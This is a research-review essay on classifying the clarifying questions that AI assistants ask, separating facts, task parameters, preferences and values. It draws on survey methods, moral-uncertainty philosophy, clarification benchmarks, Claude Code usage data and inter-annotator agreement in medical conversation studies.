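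The same thing happens with choices that look much more like values. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over a cheaper one that saved fewer. Other people saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in a number that would make the two equally good. Judging by those numbers, only 4% would have chosen the programme that saved more lives. In another experiment, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer. How to trade lives against money is a value question, and people's answers depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

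The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, but still saw these reversals in experiments with real incentives and economists running the sessions. Later experiments eliminated reversals by using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This supports a different reading of the evidence, that people had settled preferences all along but expressed them badly until they had practice.

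That reading may be right for some of the gamblers. But the penalties may also have taught people to be consistent, in which case their final ranking may not have existed before the experiment. The daughter will choose a care home for her father once or twice in her life, without market penalties for inconsistency. Slovic applies the idea of constructed preferences to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as homes and surgical treatments. The idea would not fit a long-settled preference, such as that of someone who has preferred tea to coffee for forty years.

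If the daughter had no settled view before the model asked, her answer shows how she weighs the considerations that this wording brought to mind. That is still evidence about her, since another daughter might weigh them differently, but it does not reveal a ranking she already held. The model's uncertainty about θ did not fall in the ordinary sense, because for this comparison there was no θ to learn. At most, the model has learned what she says now and can better guess what she will stand by next week.

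If her father had a firm view all along, her improvised answer shows only her picture of him.

A model can check how settled an answer is by asking the question in two ways. It might ask the daughter to choose between a home with a lively common room and one with larger bedrooms, and later ask how much extra she would pay per month for each feature. Because people are used to putting a price on bedroom space but not on company, she may choose the common room yet offer more for the larger bedroom, as people did with the air and the computer. If both answers favour the same home, the model has more reason to rely on them.

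Slovic cites work comparing people who design surveys of environmental values to architects rather than archaeologists, because they build a defensible expression of value instead of uncovering an existing one. He also describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that if a patient's preferences take shape while a doctor explains the options, the doctor is helping to form them and should do so consciously and without dominating the patient. The same responsibility would apply to a model that is the first to ask the daughter what her father could bear to lose.

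### What he cares about and what ought to be done

Suppose the father does have settled values. If he puts company first, that is a fact about him, whether or not anybody knows it. A factual question is a question about how things are, including facts about the person, so "Does company or independence matter more to him?" is a factual question. The same is true of every value question about a person, which seems to make the separate label redundant.

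The conclusion is true, but the label is still useful. His blood pressure and his priorities are both facts about him. Learning his blood pressure helps a model predict what will happen to him in each home, while learning his priorities helps it judge how good each result would be for him. In the formula for expected utility, his blood pressure is part of s and his priorities are θ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about ethics: there can be an important gap between facts and values even if values are a special kind of fact.

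The more serious mistake is to treat a question about what a person cares about as a question about what ought to be done. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from moral or evaluative matters rather than descriptive ones. In its example, Alice can spend £20 on a meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows every relevant empirical fact about what the money could do, but she may still not know whether she is obliged to donate it, because she doesn't know how strong her duties to distant strangers are.

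The daughter could be in the same position. Suppose her father has told her plainly that he would rather risk a fall at home than be safe somewhere else. She knows what he cares about, but not whether she may overrule him.

| Question | What the uncertainty is about | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is he to fall at home? | The world | His medical history |
| Does he care more about safety or about staying at home? | His values | What he says and what he has chosen before |
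| May his daughter overrule him for his own safety? | Morality | Moral argument, together with the facts above |

In MacAskill and colleagues' terms, an assistant that is unsure of θ is uncertain about a descriptive matter. Moral uncertainty would need a third unknown in the formula. MacAskill and colleagues represent moral uncertainty by giving a person a degree of belief in each of several moral theories and asking how strong the reasons for each option are under each theory. Their default proposal is to choose the option with the strongest reasons on average, weighted by those beliefs. If the daughter is 70% confident that she should respect her father's wishes and 30% confident that she should put his safety first, hearing more about his wishes may change what she should do under the first view, but it gives her no obvious reason to change the 70%.

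A model could ask many questions about people's values while being quite certain of its own moral standards. ClarifyDelphi comes close to the opposite failing. It tries to reduce uncertainty about a moral verdict, but only the circumstances are uncertain, because Delphi's standards stay fixed.

Some philosophical theories bring the two questions closer together. On one view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls internalism about reasons, a person has a reason to do something only if it connects suitably with what motivates them. If that is right, nobody can say what the daughter has reason to do without knowing what she cares about. The questions would still differ, because her reasons depend on her own motives and she also cares about her son, so her father's priorities wouldn't settle what she has reason to do. Philosophers who think moral judgements are neither true nor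 false have even less reason to merge the two questions, because they can still agree that there is a true answer about what her father cares about.

A model can further blur the line between facts and values by asking its user a moral question. If it asks, "Would it be wrong to move him without telling him?", and the daughter says yes, it has learned her moral opinion, which is a fact about her and probably a revealing one. Whether her opinion is also good evidence of what would be wrong depends on how well she judges such matters.

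### A difference of degree

None of these cases requires a sharp line between facts and values. Putnam argues against an absolute division, and his examples leave room for differences of degree. Four questions about how a home would treat the father can illustrate such differences.

- Do the staff knock before they enter a room?
- Are the staff respectful?
- If a carer had to help him wash, would he find it undignified?
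- If he could keep his privacy only by running a one-in-ten risk of a fall each year, would he?

The first question is about behaviour that anyone could observe. The second is also about behaviour, but answering it fully requires a standard of respect, and two honest visitors could see the same things and disagree. The third takes the treatment as given and asks mainly for his view of it. The fourth states the risk and asks how he weighs it against something else he cares about. The proportion of fact to value changes from one question to the next, but we can see that the first and last have different subjects without saying exactly where fact stops.

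A question is "mixed" when a full answer would have to settle both something about the circumstances and something about what a person cares about. If it were enough for both to influence the answer, nearly every question would be mixed. The daughter's budget, for example, depends on both facts and priorities, but the question about it is still a task parameter because a full answer settles only the price limit.

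| Question | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Has he agreed to the move? | User-held fact | It may decide what is right, but a full answer settles only what he has said |
| Are the staff respectful? | Mixed | A full answer covers how they behave and whether that is good enough |
| Would the washing arrangements be undignified for him? | Mixed | A full answer covers what the arrangements are and how he would regard them |
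| If a carer had to help him wash, would he find it undignified? | Value | The question fixes the main fact and asks for his evaluation |
| Does company or independence matter more to him? | Value | The answer is a fact about him, but its subject is what he holds important |
| Why did he turn down the last home? | Mixed | The reason may be the stairs, the loss of his freedom, or both |

The label depends on what the question is about, so it doesn't change if the daughter makes up her mind while answering. "Does company or independence matter more to him?" is still a value question even if she has no settled view.

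"Why" questions are the hardest to label in advance as questions about facts or values. If the daughter says the last home had no lift, the model has learned about a building and her father's knees. If she says he couldn't stand having to sign out whenever he went for a walk, it has learned about a rule at the home and, quite possibly, what he would least like to give up.

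## Taxonomies of what questions are about

To count a model's questions about values, a researcher needs a set of classes to sort its questions into. Several fields, including medicine, already have one. The test for each scheme is whether it puts questions with different targets into different classes. If a scheme puts "Ground floor or upper floor?" in the same class as "If he cannot have both, does company or independence matter more to him?", it merges preferences with values, and the researcher can't tell from the size of the class how many questions are about values.

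Most existing schemes merge at least two of the four main things a question can be about, which are facts, task parameters, preferences and values. This becomes a problem when somebody uses a scheme to count value questions, which few of the designers wanted to do.

### Surveys, interviews and requirements

The sociologist Don Dillman, an authority on survey design, divides survey questions into those about attitudes (how people feel about something), beliefs (what they think is true), behaviour (what they do) and attributes (what they are). A guide to survey questions from Greater Dandenong, a council in Melbourne, has a section on distinguishing the same four types.

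The division works well for facts. If the daughter says her father goes out every day, she is reporting his behaviour. If she says he would fall on the stairs, she is stating a belief, which may be wrong. But the division would class both her liking for ground-floor rooms and the priority she gives to company as attitudes. The monthly budget has no obvious place, probably because surveys are designed to measure people, not to carry out their requests.

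Public opinion researchers do separate attitudes from values. The National Academies' *Measurement and Analysis of Public Opinion* (2022) describes values as more general moral orientations that are not about any specific object, and treats both as possible reasons for a person's opinions. By that definition, the daughter's liking for Home N is an attitude, while putting company first is closer to a value because it could apply to any home. Like the transfer test, the definition can miss a value tied to one particular object, such as a man's determination to die in his own house.

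Interviewers who ask open-ended questions often use a list of question types by the evaluation researcher Michael Quinn Patton, which covers experience and behaviour, opinions and values, feelings, knowledge, the senses, and background. *Crash course in writing open ended questions*, a guide on the State of Maine's website, has a similar list. Its knowledge type covers factual information, while its opinions and values type also includes intentions, desires, aspirations and goals, with the sample question "What do you think about ____?"

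"What do you think about the food at Home N?" therefore belongs in the same class as the question about company and independence. This does little harm in an interview, because the interviewer hears the answer and can ask a follow-up. But someone who counted "opinion and values" questions in a thousand transcripts could report a great interest in values even if most of those questions were about things like food.

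The psychologists Arthur Graesser and Natalie Person sorted the questions that students and tutors ask into 18 classes, mostly by the kind of answer each calls for. Their "judgmental" class is for questions about the value the answerer places on an idea or a piece of advice. Value questions seem to belong there, along with "What do you think of this definition?", which a tutor may ask only to see whether the student has understood. Other classes also group questions with different targets. "What is the monthly budget?" and "How many stairs are there?" both call for a quantity, and the class for questions that offer alternatives would fit both the choice of floor and the choice between company and independence.

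Requirements engineering, the work of establishing what software should do, has a sharper line between facts and wishes. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson distinguish indicative statements, which describe the world as it is regardless of what the software does, from optative statements, which describe how people want it to be. Suppose a care home orders a program that lists who is in the building. "Every visitor signs in" is indicative if visitors already do so and optative if the manager only wishes they would. If the programmer mistakes the wish for a fact, the list will omit visitors who don't sign in.

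However, everything somebody wants is optative, including a price limit, a ground-floor room and a life with more company. Ivan Jureta and colleagues later divided statements by the state of mind they express. Beliefs become assumptions about the world, desires become goals, intentions become plans, and attitudes become evaluations, for example that one way of meeting a goal is better than another. Comparisons get their own class, but preferences ("ground floor rather than upper floor") and values ("company rather than independence") still both fall in it.

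### What a question does and what a request lacks

Schemes for classifying clarifying questions are often based on the conversation instead of the subject. In *Analysing Clarification in Asynchronous Information-Seeking Conversations*, Tavakoli, Zamani and colleagues found six types of clarifying question in comments from three Stack Exchange sites, on quantitative finance, the English language, and science fiction and fantasy. People post questions on these sites, and readers can ask for more detail before answering.

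| Type | What the example asks | Target in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity or incompleteness | How much money the poster assumed at the start | Task parameter |
| Confirmation | Whether the answer has to be a single word | Task parameter |
| General | Whether the poster would like to be more specific | None in particular |
| Incorrectness | Whether a number is really 62 and not 66 | Fact |
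| Paraphrasing | Whether the poster wants to know how to write an exchange simulator | Meaning of the request |
| Suggestion | Whether a certain book would help | Fact |

The types describe what the commenter is doing, such as filling a gap or checking an impression. "Can he climb stairs?", "What is the monthly budget?" and "Does company or independence matter more to him?" would all come under ambiguity or incompleteness if the daughter had left those things out of her post. A small change of wording can also change a question's type without changing what it is about. For example, rewording "What is your budget?" as "Is your budget £4,000?" turns a question that fills a gap into a request for confirmation.

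Ambiguity and confirmation were the most common types, so counting questions by type would not show what most of them are about. The labels also contain errors. Tavakoli and colleagues labelled 376 comments by hand and trained a program to label the rest. Annotators checked a tenth of the program's labels and found 72% of those accurate. Two earlier schemes that they describe, each with seven types, classify questions in much the same way. One has a class for questions about reasons, which would include both "Why did he turn down the last home?" and "Why does the program crash?"

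*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) classifies the request instead of the question. Its benchmark has about 12,000 queries, and the ambiguous ones fall into eight categories. In two of them, the query mentions something outside the model's knowledge or contradicts itself. In another two, a word or phrase has several meanings ("Source of the Nile" is also a board game) or a pronoun could refer to anyone. In the remaining four, the query makes sense but lacks a detail about a person, a time, a place or something else. The models tested, including Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are now of historical interest only.

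The category for missing personal details, "whom", covers preferences. Zhang and colleagues give expertise as an example of such a detail, but their sample query asks for gift ideas for the user's mother, and the recommended reply is to ask about her preferences. Expertise is a fact about the user, so "whom" combines facts with preferences. A question about what the mother values most would also have to go in this category. The category contains 762 of the 5,782 ambiguous queries, or 13%. The number that call for a question about preferences could be much lower, or higher if some of the 1,255 queries in the leftover category, "what", also depend on taste.

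A label such as "whom" helps explain why a request is hard to answer, but it doesn't describe what the model asks next. Given the same request for gift ideas, a model could ask how much the user wants to spend, how old the mother is, whether she likes gardening, or whether she would rather have a present or an afternoon with her child.

### Intent, preferences and missing information

More recent schemes come closer to separating targets. *AskStream* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests models that watch a video as it plays and can wait, answer a question from the user, or ask one of their own. The benchmark groups its 1,401 questions about 438 videos by four kinds of uncertainty, with two subtasks each.

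| Kind of uncertainty | First subtask | Second subtask |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit video uncertainty | The important object is blurred | The camera is in the wrong place |
| Implicit video uncertainty | The model lacks personal information about something it can see | The model doesn't know what a user's own gesture or action means |
| User intent | The question is ambiguous | The question assumes something false about the video |
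| User preference | The model doesn't know the user's style or interests | The preferences it has on file are out of date |

Separate classes for intent and preference are an improvement on "whom". Asking which of two people the user means is meant to clarify the question, while asking about the user's interests is meant to tailor the answer to them.

The boundary between facts and the rest is less clear. Suppose the daughter films her father's room and asks what his oldest friend has brought him. The video shows three visitors but doesn't identify the friend. Only the daughter can supply this user-held fact, but AskStream classifies the problem as uncertainty about the video. If she asks why the nurse left the window open when the video shows it closed, AskStream classifies the problem as uncertainty about her intent, although the model has to correct a factual mistake and already has the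 information to do so.

The scheme has no class for values. The nearest is preference, which Wang and colleagues illustrate with style and interests. If the benchmark included a question about whether the father would give up company for independence, it would fall under preference.

The main score, Ask-F1, covers all eight subtasks and combines an asking score with an answering score as F1 combines precision and recall. The asking score is an average in which a wrong or badly timed question scores 0 and a correct one scores between 1 and 0, depending on how early it comes in the time allowed. The answering score averages the final answers in the same way, but only over turns in which the model asked correctly and in time. A model with 0.4 for asking and 0.8 for answering gets 0.53. The best model reached 52.18%, and the best of those built to respond during a live video reached 7.22%. A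 request for a sharper picture counts as much as a question about the user's interests, so the overall score can't show how well a model asks about preferences.

In software, the missing information is easier to check. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) took 112 issues (reports of faults or requests for changes in a program) that experts had rated as badly underspecified, and sorted the gaps the experts described into six information needs. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one issue can have several gaps.

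| Information need | Share of issues | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | 65% | Fact |
| Implementation details | 37% | Task parameter or preference |
| Expected behaviour | 33% | Fact, task parameter or preference |
| External references | 15% | Fact |
| Reproduction steps | 12% | Fact |
| Version or environment | 3% | Fact |

The first and third percentages come from the paper's table of categories and are uncertain, because the discussion of results swaps them, giving 65% for expected behaviour and 33% for error information. If the table is right, the most common gap is about what went wrong, which is a fact, but if the discussion is right, it is about what should happen instead, which people often have to decide.

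Even the correct percentage for expected behaviour would not show how many of those questions are about facts and how many are about values. Mathematics determines the right output of a program that calculates a square root, but the people who run a booking program decide whether it should list the cheapest flight or the earliest one first. Implementation details also mix the two, since they include both constraints that any repair must respect and the approach that somebody would like the programmer to take.

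Vijayvargiya and colleagues then measured which kinds of information a programming agent needed most. They removed one to three kinds from issues, and the agent's success rate fell from 43.8% on the full issues to 23.7% on 700 shortened versions. They used Shapley values to estimate how much each kind contributed to success on average when combined with the others. Error information had the highest value (0.183), compared with 0.057 for expected behaviour, but the margins of error overlapped and they treat the order only as a trend.

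They used these results to train CLARITI, a small model that asks questions before the agent starts work. The training rewards questions that the user can answer and that target useful information. CLARITI matched the success rate of GPT-5's questions (36.8%) while asking 3.0 questions per issue, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues judged whether a user could answer a question by having GPT-5 check whether the information appeared in the full version of the issue. A question about whether a developer cares more about keeping old programs working or about having simpler code therefore counts as unanswerable if the issue doesn't mention it, even though she may know the answer. This shortcut is reasonable for repairing faults, where most of the useful information is technical. But it also means the training discourages questions about priorities that nobody wrote down,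 so the absence of such questions from CLARITI's output wouldn't show that developers had nothing to say about them.

### Questions about facts alone

Toles, Huang and Yu (2025), in *Learning and Evaluating Factual Clarification Question Generation Without Examples*, avoid merging targets by testing only questions about facts. They note that people can usually answer questions about their own intent but may not know the facts. A good factual question should therefore be easy to answer, such as whether someone earned more than a certain amount rather than exactly how much they earned.

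The opening example is a user who asks how to clean up a chemical spill. The model needs to know which chemical spilled, because water can make an alkali metal explode and sweeping up a fine powder can put poison in the air.

The benchmark uses trivia questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. One question is when the composer of *Persian Surgery Dervishes* was born. The full set of facts includes a sentence naming Terry Riley as the composer and another giving his date of birth.

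1. The researchers delete one of the necessary facts at random, in this case the one with the date of birth.
2. The model under test reads what is left and asks one question. A good one would be "When was Terry Riley born?"
3. A second model replies by choosing a sentence from a fixed list. The list contains the deleted fact, the other necessary facts, and about 39 irrelevant ones on average, such as the birth date of a different composer.
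4. A third model tries to answer the trivia question with the reply added to the remaining facts.

The score measures how much of the loss the question repaired:

recovery = 100 · (R_reply − R_incomplete) / (R_complete − R_incomplete)

R is how closely the third model's answer matches the correct one, from 0 to 1. If R averaged 0.4 with a fact missing, 0.6 with all the facts and 0.5 after the reply, recovery would be 50%. The third model is deliberately small because a larger one might supply the deleted fact from its training.

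On 7,404 problems, GPT-4o's questions recovered 41.7% and Llama 3 8B's recovered 26.9%. Just repeating the trivia question recovered 22.5%, probably because the second model tends to choose replies that share words with the question. One of the researchers also wrote questions for 400 problems, and on those GPT-4o's questions recovered 48% as much as the researcher's.

Toles and colleagues also had Llama 3 write questions repeatedly, kept those that drew out the deleted fact, and trained the model on them. Recovery rose from 26.9% to 37.2%, a relative increase of about 38%, though their abstract gives it as 27.6%. Both GPT-4o and Llama 3 date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

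The benchmark's scores have a clear meaning, which is rare among these schemes. A high score shows that a model can identify a missing fact and ask for it. The benchmark doesn't separate facts held by the user from other facts, since Toles and colleagues allow the answer to come from a user, an expert or a database. But the scores are clearly not evidence about learning preferences or values. Readers could mistake them for such evidence if someone reported them only as skill at "asking clarifying questions".

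### Why Claude Code stops

Anthropic's figures on Claude Code are among the few that cover large-scale real use. The reasons for stopping that Claude identified in the sample of 500,000 turns could cover the following targets.

| Reason for stopping | Share | Possible targets |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between proposed approaches | 35% | Preference, value or task parameter |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Fact |
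| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Any |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | User-held fact, permission |
| To get approval before taking action | 11% | Permission |

The third column is an interpretation of the class names, not part of Anthropic's results. Credentials are hard to place because a password is something the user knows, but sharing it also gives the agent access to an account. Approval falls outside the four main targets, and this is the only scheme here with a class for it.

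The largest class is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a programmer is building an app for care homes and Claude stops to offer two ways to store the data. If they differ only in speed, the choice is technical. If one records where residents go, so that staff can find them quickly, and the other keeps their movements private, the programmer has to weigh safety against privacy. Both cases would count as a choice between approaches. The 35% could therefore consist entirely of technical choices or include many choices between priorities, though the first is much more likely in ordinary programming.

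None of the five classes has values in its name, but this is weak evidence that questions about values were absent. Anthropic had Claude describe the reason for each stop and group similar reasons, rather than starting from a list of targets. People then combined some of the groups and edited their names. Questions about privacy, fairness and safety might have been too varied to form their own group and been spread across the others. The five classes add up to 92%, and Anthropic notes that they are not exhaustive.

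Claude's labels may also be wrong. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading users' conversations, though they checked classifications against internal data where they could. In a related task, they found that Claude was nearly always correct when it judged that an action involved no human, but it sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. They report no comparable figure for the reasons Claude stops.

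Users' interruptions give some indication of what Claude failed to ask. In a separate sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), while only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Some corrections may have concerned things the programmer wanted all along, so these figures don't show that Claude understood programmers' priorities.

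Anthropic also found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. More complex work might involve more conflicts between things people care about, or just more technical decisions. The published classes don't show which of these explains the difference.

### The schemes side by side

None of these schemes uses the four targets, so matching them requires some judgement. The table shows where a question with each target would fit most naturally.

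| Scheme | Facts | Task parameters | Preferences | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Beliefs, behaviour, attributes | No class | Attitudes | Attitudes |
| Public opinion | No class | No class | Attitudes | Values |
| Interviews | Knowledge, behaviour, senses, background | No class | Opinions and values | Opinions and values |
| Tutoring | Most of the 18 classes | Several, including quantities | Judgmental, alternatives | Judgmental, alternatives |
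| Requirements, by mood | Indicative | Optative | Optative | Optative |
| Requirements, by state of mind | Beliefs | Desires | Desires, attitudes | Desires, attitudes |
| Stack Exchange | Ambiguity, confirmation, incorrectness | Ambiguity, confirmation | Ambiguity, confirmation | Ambiguity, confirmation |
| CLAMBER | Whom and others | When, where, what | Whom, what | Whom, what |
| AskStream | Video uncertainty, intent | Intent, if anywhere | Preference | Preference, if anywhere |
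| Software issues | Error information and four others | Expected behaviour, implementation details | Expected behaviour, implementation details | Implementation details, if anywhere |
| Factual benchmark | The deleted fact | No class | No class | No class |
| Claude Code | Diagnostic information, credentials | Vague requests, choice of approach | Choice of approach | Choice of approach |

Only the public-opinion scheme has a separate class for values, and it has none for facts or task parameters. The other schemes either have no class for value questions or group them with preferences. They usually treat facts in the most detail. The nine cases of uncertainty that Li and colleagues found in customer-service conversations follow the same pattern, with one class for intent and preference together and eight for everything else.

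This is probably because the designers divided questions only as far as their work required. An assistant told "ground floor" can narrow the search without knowing whether the father wants a garden or has bad knees. A programmer told "use the second approach" can start writing code. Public opinion researchers, by contrast, try to explain why people hold their views, and the difference between an attitude and a value is part of that explanation.

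A simpler possibility is that value questions have no class because hardly anyone asks them. The software study offers some support for this, since Vijayvargiya and colleagues checked another 50 issues after drawing up their six needs and found nothing that required a seventh. Value questions may well be rare in reports of software faults, but that doesn't show how often a model should ask them when someone is choosing a care home. Annotators also have no reason to propose a new class when they can put a question about priorities in an existing one, such as "implementation details".

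A researcher can combine two classes after labelling, for instance by merging values into preferences to compare the results with AskStream. Splitting one requires returning to the original questions, which Anthropic's researchers could not read. To count value questions, a researcher therefore needs a separate class for them before labelling starts, even if it turns out to be empty.

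## How annotators label question targets

A separate class for value questions is useful only once annotators agree on how to apply it. Two careful annotators using the same list of classes can report different shares of value questions because they divide the conversation differently, or because only one of them has read the user's answers. Medical researchers have the longest experience with these choices, from recording and coding conversations between doctors and patients.

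### How much text gets one label

Suppose a model writes to the daughter: "What is the monthly budget, and when should he move? If he cannot have both, does company or independence matter more to him?" The message has two sentences and three questions, two about task parameters and one about a value. The share labeled as value questions is a third if annotators label each question, half if they label each sentence, and 100% if they only note whether a message contains a value question.

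Zeng and Nakano (2025), in *Schema-Guided Response Generation using Multi-Frame Dialogue State for Motivational Interviewing Systems*, allowed at most one label per sentence. They were testing a chatbot for motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change a habit such as overeating. One label is enough for a short question such as "How important is it to you?" But when one sentence contains questions about both a budget and a date, the annotator has to ignore one of them.

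*An Annotation Scheme and Classifier for Personal Facts in Dialogue* (Zaitsev, 2026) handles double content differently. Its scheme sorts statements that people make about themselves, one fact at a time. "I am 25 and I work at a factory" contains two facts, so annotators mark it as invalid and note that it should be split. Splitting is also the better rule for questions, because a count that drops one of two targets will be wrong.

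A statement can still fit several classes after splitting. Zaitsev's example is "I enjoy playing guitar", which could be a preference, a routine activity or a personal characteristic. Annotators must list every class that applies, then choose a main one by fixed rules. Under these rules, "I am a doctor" is a characteristic but "I work as a doctor" is a routine activity, and a verb such as "like" or "love" makes a statement a preference rather than a routine. The rules make annotators more consistent, partly by tying the label to the wording. The final dataset keeps only the main class, so its users cannot tell which statements were borderline.

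### Before or after the answer

An annotator who reads the answer may label its content instead of the question. If the daughter answers the budget question with "£4,000, because the rest is for my son's fees", the annotator may label it a value question, but nobody would if she answered only "£4,000". The same question would then get different labels depending on how much she explained.

Fleming, Prasad and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and predictors of shared decision-making in goals-of-care clinician-family meetings*, studied 72 meetings at seven US hospitals in which clinicians and families discussed the aims of treatment for patients with strokes, head injuries and similar conditions. For each meeting, coders noted whether each of ten elements of shared decision-making was present, including "elicit patient values and preferences". They counted that element as present if a clinician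 asked whether the patient had ever spoken about what they would want, or if a relative said, without being asked, "He wouldn't want this!"

This rule suits the study's purpose, since a patient's wishes can inform a decision about life support no matter who brings them up. But "elicit" suggests that somebody asked, so a reader who took the element's frequency as a measure of asking would count questions that clinicians never asked. And because each meeting is coded as a whole, a single exclamation counts as much as half an hour of careful questions.

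*Communication competences of multiple sclerosis neurologists during advance care planning conversations* (Giordano, De Panfilis and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18 conversations in which Italian neurologists and people with progressive multiple sclerosis planned future care. Each time a patient expressed an emotion, coders recorded whether the neurologist had elicited it or the patient had volunteered it. The neurologists elicited 149 of these expressions and the patients volunteered 124. Coders could record expressions of wishes and values in the same way.

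Researchers also have to decide whose view of the conversation a label represents. In *Perceptions and observations of shared decision making during pediatric otolaryngology surgical consultations*, Evong, Chorney and colleagues (2019) filmed 117 consultations about operations on young children. Two observers used the 12-item OPTION scale to rate how far the surgeon involved the parents in the decision. The observers agreed closely, and their median score was 14 out of 48, but the parents' own median rating was 85 out of 100. The observers' scores did not correlate significantly with either the parents' or the surgeons' ratings.

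The observers may have missed things that mattered to the parents, or the parents may have been generous. Either way, the observers' agreement shows that they applied the scale alike, not that the people in the room would have described the consultation the same way. For a model's questions, annotators can better justify their labels if they label what a full answer would settle, because they can judge that from the question and the conversation before it, without guessing at the model's intention or the user's impression.

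### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators will agree on some labels by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of items on which the annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used every label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

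Suppose annotators A and B each label the same 100 questions.

| | B: value | B: not value |
|---|---|---|
| **A: value** | 6 | 4 |
| **A: not value** | 4 | 86 |

Annotator A and a second annotator agree on 92 of 100 questions. Each labels 10 of them "value", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. An annotator who labelled every question "not value" without reading it would agree with A 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

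A and B also each labelled 10% of the questions "value", but they agreed on only 6 of the 14 questions that at least one of them gave that label.

Kappa and plain agreement can differ widely, as they did in Zaitsev, where two people labelled the same 315 statements. They agreed on 91.4% about whether a chatbot should return to the subject later and on 78.1% about the main class, but kappa was 0.53 for the first judgement and 0.75 for the second. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement on returning to the subject, because the answer was nearly always the same, but only about 13% on the main class.

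Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to more than two annotators. For scores, researchers often use an intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation that comes from real differences between items rather than from the raters. On a widely used scale, a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. But overall kappa can be good even when agreement on a rare class is poor, so anyone counting value questions needs a separate agreement figure for "value" against all other classes.

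### Values and treatment wishes in medicine

Some medical researchers separate a patient's values from their treatment preferences and their understanding of the illness. *Content of Serious Illness Care conversation documentation* (King, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) examines 175 records that hospital doctors in Calgary wrote after talking to seriously ill patients. Raters marked each of the codebook's 17 elements, which are grouped into four domains, as present or absent.

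| Domain | Elements | Closest question target |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and values | 7 | Value |
| Prognosis and understanding of the illness | 4 | Fact |
| End-of-life care planning | 4 | Preference or task parameter |
| Care orders and life-sustaining treatment | 2 | Preference |

The last column is an interpretation. Under this scheme, a patient's belief that she will recover, her refusal of a ventilator and her wish to be near her grandchildren go in three different domains. The values domain can also include statements that aren't about values. King and colleagues removed an element for quality of life from it and added one for the patient's strengths, to match a change in the doctors' interview guide. A patient who says she draws strength from her faith is probably describing something she values, but one who says she has always been stubborn may only be describing her temperament.

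Four raters scored the same 20 records to check their agreement. The intraclass correlation was 0.914 for the average of all four raters' scores and 0.726 for a single rater's. King and colleagues describe agreement above 0.90 as excellent. The single-rater figure applies to most of the data, because the raters divided the remaining records between them. It is just below 0.75, the lower limit King and colleagues give for good agreement. They don't report agreement separately for each domain, so the raters could have agreed about treatment orders and disagreed about values.

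These labels describe what doctors wrote down, which may differ from what they asked. Doctors were meant to ask everything in the interview guide, which covered goals, fears and the trade-offs a patient would accept for the chance of more time. Yet after adjustment for age, frailty and other factors, they recorded 0.7 fewer elements about goals and values for patients receiving comfort care than for those who were to be resuscitated, and 2.1 more about end-of-life planning. King and colleagues suggest that doctors naturally write down what seems most relevant. An annotator who works from a summary of a chat instead of the chat itself faces the same problem.

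Fleming and colleagues put values and preferences in one element but use separate elements for the family's understanding and the family's opinion about treatment. Their three coders reached a kappa of 0.86 on seven transcripts. Agreement was probably this high in part because the coders only had to agree that an element occurred somewhere in the meeting, not on which sentence contained it.

A scale can also leave values out altogether. OPTION has items on a patient's expectations and fears, but Giordano and colleagues found none on exploring values, so they added one. The intraclass correlation between their two raters was 0.80 for the total score on the original scale. With only 18 conversations, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.54 to 0.92.

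Finer classes can make agreement much harder. In *‘We don’t know for sure’*, Medendorp, Hillen and colleagues (2019) had 29 Dutch genetic counsellors advise an actor playing a patient. The researchers used 42 codes, grouped as scientific, practical or personal, for the uncertainties that counsellors mentioned. After ten consultations, the two coders' mean kappa for these uncertainties and the counsellors' responses to them was only 0.16. Both coders then coded every consultation and settled their differences by discussion.

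Discussing disagreements catches slips and gives researchers one set of labels. But it can't show that another pair of coders would reach the same conclusions, and the more confident coder may persuade the other. These problems matter most for rare classes. Only about four of the 1,207 uncertainties (0.3%) were labeled personal, so relabeling a few others as personal could have doubled the figure. Researchers who settle disagreements by discussion should therefore report the kappa from before the discussion and keep the original labels.

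### Counselling questions and personal facts

Zeng and Nakano's scheme is closer to the task of labelling a model's questions. It has five classes for questions that encourage a client to consider changing and six for questions about planning the change. These examples come from their definitions, but the targets are an interpretation.

| Class | Example | Likely target |
|---|---|---|
| Desire | "How would you like things to change?" | Preference |
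| Ability | "How confident are you that you can actually do it?" | User-held fact |
| Reasons | "Why do you want more exercise?" | Mixed |
| Need | "How important is it to you?" | Value, or a means to something valued |
| Setting a date | "When is it likely to be ready?" | Task parameter |

Four annotators first agreed on their criteria using a few dialogues, then measured their agreement on three new ones. Fleiss's kappa was 0.60, and Cohen's kappa for each pair ranged from 0.56 to 0.73. They then divided the remaining dialogues among themselves, so most labels rest on one person's judgement.

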